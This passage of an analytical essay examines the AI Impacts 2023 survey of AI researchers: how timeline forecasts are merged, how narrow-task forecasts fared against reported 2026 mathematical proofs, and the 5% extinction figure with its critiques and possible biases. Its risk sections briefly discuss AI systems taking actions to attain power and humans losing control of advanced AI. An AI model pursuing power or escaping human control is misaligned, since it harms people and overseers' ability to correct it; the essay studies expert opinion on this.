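One reason to keep the questions apart is that the merged date depends on a weighting that the data don't determine. Another is that the gap between the answers is evidence about how far to trust them, and merging makes it look like ordinary disagreement between experts. Two people with identical beliefs could end up at opposite edges of the shaded area because they received different questions. Adamczewski concedes this in a footnote, saying that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". If some of the FAOL group were forecasting adoption, the merged curve also mixes forecasts of two different events.

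The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, had a different objection to giving the two dates equal weight. He thought the contrast between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL made no sense, and proposed taking the HLMI date as what researchers believe. He considered the FAOL date useful only for comparison with other years' answers to the same question. He may be right that people thought more clearly about HLMI, and the 19-year extrapolation supports this, but he offers little evidence for it.

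Adamczewski replies that the authors already merge answers that disagree, since they average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, and that anyone who objects to merging on principle should object to that too. He has a good point about consistency, but the two framings certainly ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL only arguably do. The gap between the framings is also 17 years, compared with 70 between HLMI and FAOL. I think the case is stronger for publishing HLMI and FAOL separately and adopting his shading for each.

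AI Impacts has not settled on Adamczewski's approach. It recommended the report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Adamczewski writes that the group plans to use his code for future rounds. But the journal version of the January 2024 paper, which appeared ten months later, still averages the curves and gives 2047 and 2116 as separate dates.

### The forecasts in late 2026

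Events have already tested the survey's forecast for one of its 39 narrow tasks. In the appendix's full wording, an AI system gets a list of famous open mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The aggregate forecast gave this task a 50% chance of being feasible within 27 years, or by 2050. That is three years later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can also do this one.

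Respondents expected AI to succeed much sooner at writing a novel or short story good enough to make the New York Times best-seller list. Grace's summary put the date at about 2030. The journal version notes the 20-year gap between the predicted dates for the bestseller and the mathematics problem.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. An internal model had proved that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports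 that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. A strict reader could therefore question whether the agents worked without further human input, but 2050 now looks very late even if they did have some.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) and many others reported. This proof fits the survey's wording less well, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it together with the company's model Claude. He guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

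A 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early solution can't refute the forecast. The 20-year gap between the two tasks is easier to judge. For it to have been right, a laboratory would have had to be able to produce an AI-written bestseller in 2006. Respondents badly misjudged the gap, regardless of how good AI fiction is today.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggests how this happened. Among respondents who named years, the forecast date for AI writing bestselling fiction moved about six years earlier, while the date for routinely proving publishable theorems did not change. ChatGPT had just shown the public that machines could write fluent prose, and no advance in mathematics had been as visible. Respondents seem to have revised their forecasts only for tasks where they had watched a machine improve.

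This is still only one task out of 39, and it stands out because it made the news. Levermore's check of the 2016 forecasts supported their overall pace more than their order, and respondents may have put the mathematics problem in the wrong place in the order too. It is also poor evidence about whether 2047 is too late for HLMI, which can't arrive before machines have mastered the slowest task. Respondents gave a 50% chance of a machine installing the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040, and a proof about fluid flow doesn't help much to predict when a robot will manage that.

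## The 5% extinction figure and the case for using it, 2024–2026

The researchers who took the 2023 survey also estimated how badly human-level AI could turn out. Headlines in January 2024 reduced their answers to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. The figure comes from four questions. Everyone divided 100% probability among the five long-run outcomes of HLMI, as in earlier rounds, and was then randomly assigned one of three questions that asked more directly. Grace and colleagues had used two of these in 2022, and the third added a limit of 100 years.

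| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

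The time limit lowered the share in the last column by only six percentage points, so most people who saw a sizeable risk apparently expected it within a century. The loss-of-control question again had the higher median, but the shares behind the two medians (47% and 51%) are much closer than "5% or 10%" suggests.

Grace and colleagues describe that last column as "at least 10%" in the abstract and the discussion, but as "greater than 10%" in one passage of the results. "At least 10%" must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question is 10%, and it would be higher if 51% had given more than 10%. The error matters because many people choose 10% as a round number, and a count that left them out would probably be much smaller.

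Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists who gave that chance were about 33% of all respondents. Since 58% of all respondents gave it, more than half of them were optimists. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

By one measure, worry had declined since 2022. The share giving 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The median stayed at 5%, so it did not reflect the change. Part of the fall may come from unworried people leaving the 2022 survey early, since Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that only 73% of respondents finished it.

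### The journal version

The paper came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, 21 months after the preprint, with a more careful abstract. Grace and her coauthors dropped the opening claim that the survey was the largest of its kind and added two sentences on bias. They put "Depending on how we asked" before the range of 38% to 51%, so people who read only the abstract can now see that the question wording affected the result. They also removed "such as human extinction" from the sentence about optimists who gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

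The new sentence stating that most groups responded at similar rates is generous. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues report that researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For women the figure was 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. The introduction still describes the 2023 survey as the largest of AI researchers to date, as far as the authors know, but by April 2025 a team at University College London had published a poll of more than 4,200 (Tech Brew, 2025).

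### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main complaints soon after the preprint appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and he objected that some required him to assume HLMI would be built. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

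The assumption that HLMI will exist can't account for the 5%, because only the first question in the table contains it. The other three are about "future AI advances" or advanced AI in general, and their medians are no lower. Dietterich is right that the assumption matters in principle, since someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist should put the overall risk lower.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk diverts attention from more urgent harms. The first complaint is hard to answer. Grace and colleagues asked which traits AI systems would have by 2043, and respondents thought the least likely was taking actions to attain power. A prominent argument for AI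 as an extinction risk depends on that trait, so it is unclear what many respondents had in mind when they gave 5% or 10%.

Van Erven's second complaint is weaker because the survey also asked about the harms he wanted people to discuss. In it, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next 30 years. The figures were 73% for authoritarian control of populations and 71% for worsening inequality.

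Critics also pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several funders of AI Impacts support effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had attacked the 2022 figures, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruists should set the agenda for AI. Grace replied that she "could probably denounce EA or something", and that she thought she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct.

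She gave a fuller answer in AI Impacts' FAQ, written around the time the journal version came out. She wrote that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find and that much of the money went to respondents. She argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. This reasonably answers the charge of slanted results, but Weiss-Blatt's complaint was about which questions get asked, and funders can influence that without anyone being dishonest.

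### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most emails from strangers who want work from her. She suggested to Scientific American that the survey would therefore attract junior people, who get less email, and people eager to be heard. She also noted that Grace's team had left out AI ethics conferences.

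The 15% response rate is not unusual. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and she notes that the University College London team got 4%. But the results can still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Her main safeguard against this was an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey dealt with extinction until they opened it. The $50 payment also gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

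Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought least about the risk. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she looks only at those who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so the 5% median can't be explained by especially worried people choosing to respond.

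A drawback of this reply is that it relies on the respondents with the least basis for an opinion to show that the sample isn't packed with activists. Dietterich's doubt that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" applies especially to this group.

It also leaves room for a milder skew. Grace and her team have not published the following calculation, but it uses their figures. Suppose that the 58% of respondents who gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share among the invited researchers would then be

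(0.58 / *k*) / (0.58 / *k* + 0.42)

At *k* = 1.4, just under half of researchers would give at least 5%, so the true median would fall below 5%. This corresponds to response rates of about 18% among the more worried and 13% among the rest. Gaps of that size are ordinary, since women and industry researchers were both underrepresented by a larger factor. At *k* = 3, with response rates of about 28% and 9%, 32% of researchers would still give at least 5%.

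People who opened the survey and left could cause such a skew. Grace and colleagues count 492 who answered nothing. In the worst case, where all of them would have given less than 5%, the share at 5% or more falls to 49%, which again puts the median below 5%. Grace points out that these people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. She considers the possible bias small and is probably right, but a small bias would be enough to move this median.

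Nonresponse bias could also have made the 5% figure too low. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10%, twice that of the North Americans and Europeans.

The survey data give mixed support to Mitchell's guess about junior respondents. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, about the same share as everyone else. Among those with 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48%, so that group's median was below 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, but the citation data fit that conclusion better than the data on years of experience do.

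Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that her team could do more, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. That would be more useful than arguing about the invitation. Until someone runs that test, the exact median is uncertain, but a large group of researchers is clearly worried. Even if every researcher who didn't respond would have given less than 5%, the more than 1,500 people who gave 5% or more make up about 8% of everyone Grace's team reached.

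### Whether 5% means 5%

In 2017 Grace had wondered whether the 5% was just a misuse of small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues later found some experimental support for that doubt in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023). They asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way; a drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

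In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She also argues that the many answers of 10% or 50% can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

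The point about the higher answers is persuasive. The point about whole numbers applies only to people who have a tiny number in mind and round it badly, but people who had barely thought about the subject may well have no number in mind and write 5% just to mean "unlikely".

Grace also argues that if reflection shrank these numbers, the people who had thought most about the issue should give the lowest ones. Instead, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% on the extinction questions among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that people may think about a danger because it already worries them. They are also less dismissive of Karger's result than Grace is in the FAQ, writing that their own respondents might show a similar effect, though quantitative training may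 protect against it. They could test this by giving a random group of respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

Even if respondents mean 5%, they may not mean extinction, because all four questions also cover other outcomes. Grace wanted to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if people survive. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she admits that the share of literal extinction is therefore unknown, and that there is some evidence it is low. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, and headlines about wiping out humanity shortened it in this way.

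### Why use rough guesses at all

Grace does not defend the numbers as reliable forecasts, but in AI Impacts' FAQ she gives two reasons for paying attention to them. One is that the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about it threatening humanity's existence. People have often assumed or stated that nobody in the field does, which would be reassuring to the public if it were true. Like the case for surveys that she made to Filan in 2021, this argument hardly depends on the exact median. It would hold even with a threefold skew in who responded, but it would be much weaker if nearly all the answers were really one in a million.

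Grace and colleagues also asked the same respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Even so, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

Her other reason is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology or to regulate it rests on some view of its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes that view down. Grace argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

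Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Each guess can be treated as the truth plus an error everyone shares and a personal error. If the personal errors are independent, averaging *N* guesses shrinks them by a factor of √*N*, which is 52 for the 2,704 people who answered the first risk question, but it doesn't reduce the shared error. If AI researchers as a group overrate the power of their own technology, or underrate the dangers of their own work, a bigger survey would estimate their average answer more precisely without correcting that bias.

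Grace's team provides evidence that the errors don't all cancel. They write that the answers are so far apart that not many can be close to the truth, and that large framing effects suggest even the aggregate answer to a given question is "not an accurate guide". When a change of wording moves a whole random group in the same direction, averaging within that group can't remove the effect. Grace's team asks each question in several ways, which reveals the problem but doesn't show which wording is best.

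Other groups also give different answers. Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, while the AI experts in the same study gave 3%. The survey's closest question, which had a 100-year limit, had a median of 5%, but it also counted disempowerment. The AI experts' figure is therefore compatible with the survey's, while the superforecasters' figure is about a thirteenth of the survey's. Surveying thousands more AI researchers would not help a policymaker decide which group to believe.

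Grace recommends a more modest use of her numbers than campaigners have made. She writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the forecasts are rough estimates, and that it is often better to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues they raise than to act on the exact figures. Dietterich refused to answer her questions and disagrees with her about whether the survey was worth doing, but he made a similar recommendation, telling Scientific American that the field needs funding for careful research on each risk and benefit.

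### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for newer surveys that had found something like the 5% figure, in a post titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The FAQ still listed them as forthcoming a few months later. As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published them, so the newest published risk figures in the series are more than three years old.

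The University College London poll dates from the summer of 2024, but it asked a different question from Grace's survey. According to Tech Brew, 54% of its respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. A researcher could expect more benefits than risks and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, as nearly half of the optimists in Grace's survey did.

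Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In 2023, when Grace's team asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The two surveys asked different questions, and it is unclear who ran the newer one, so it can't replace the missing round.
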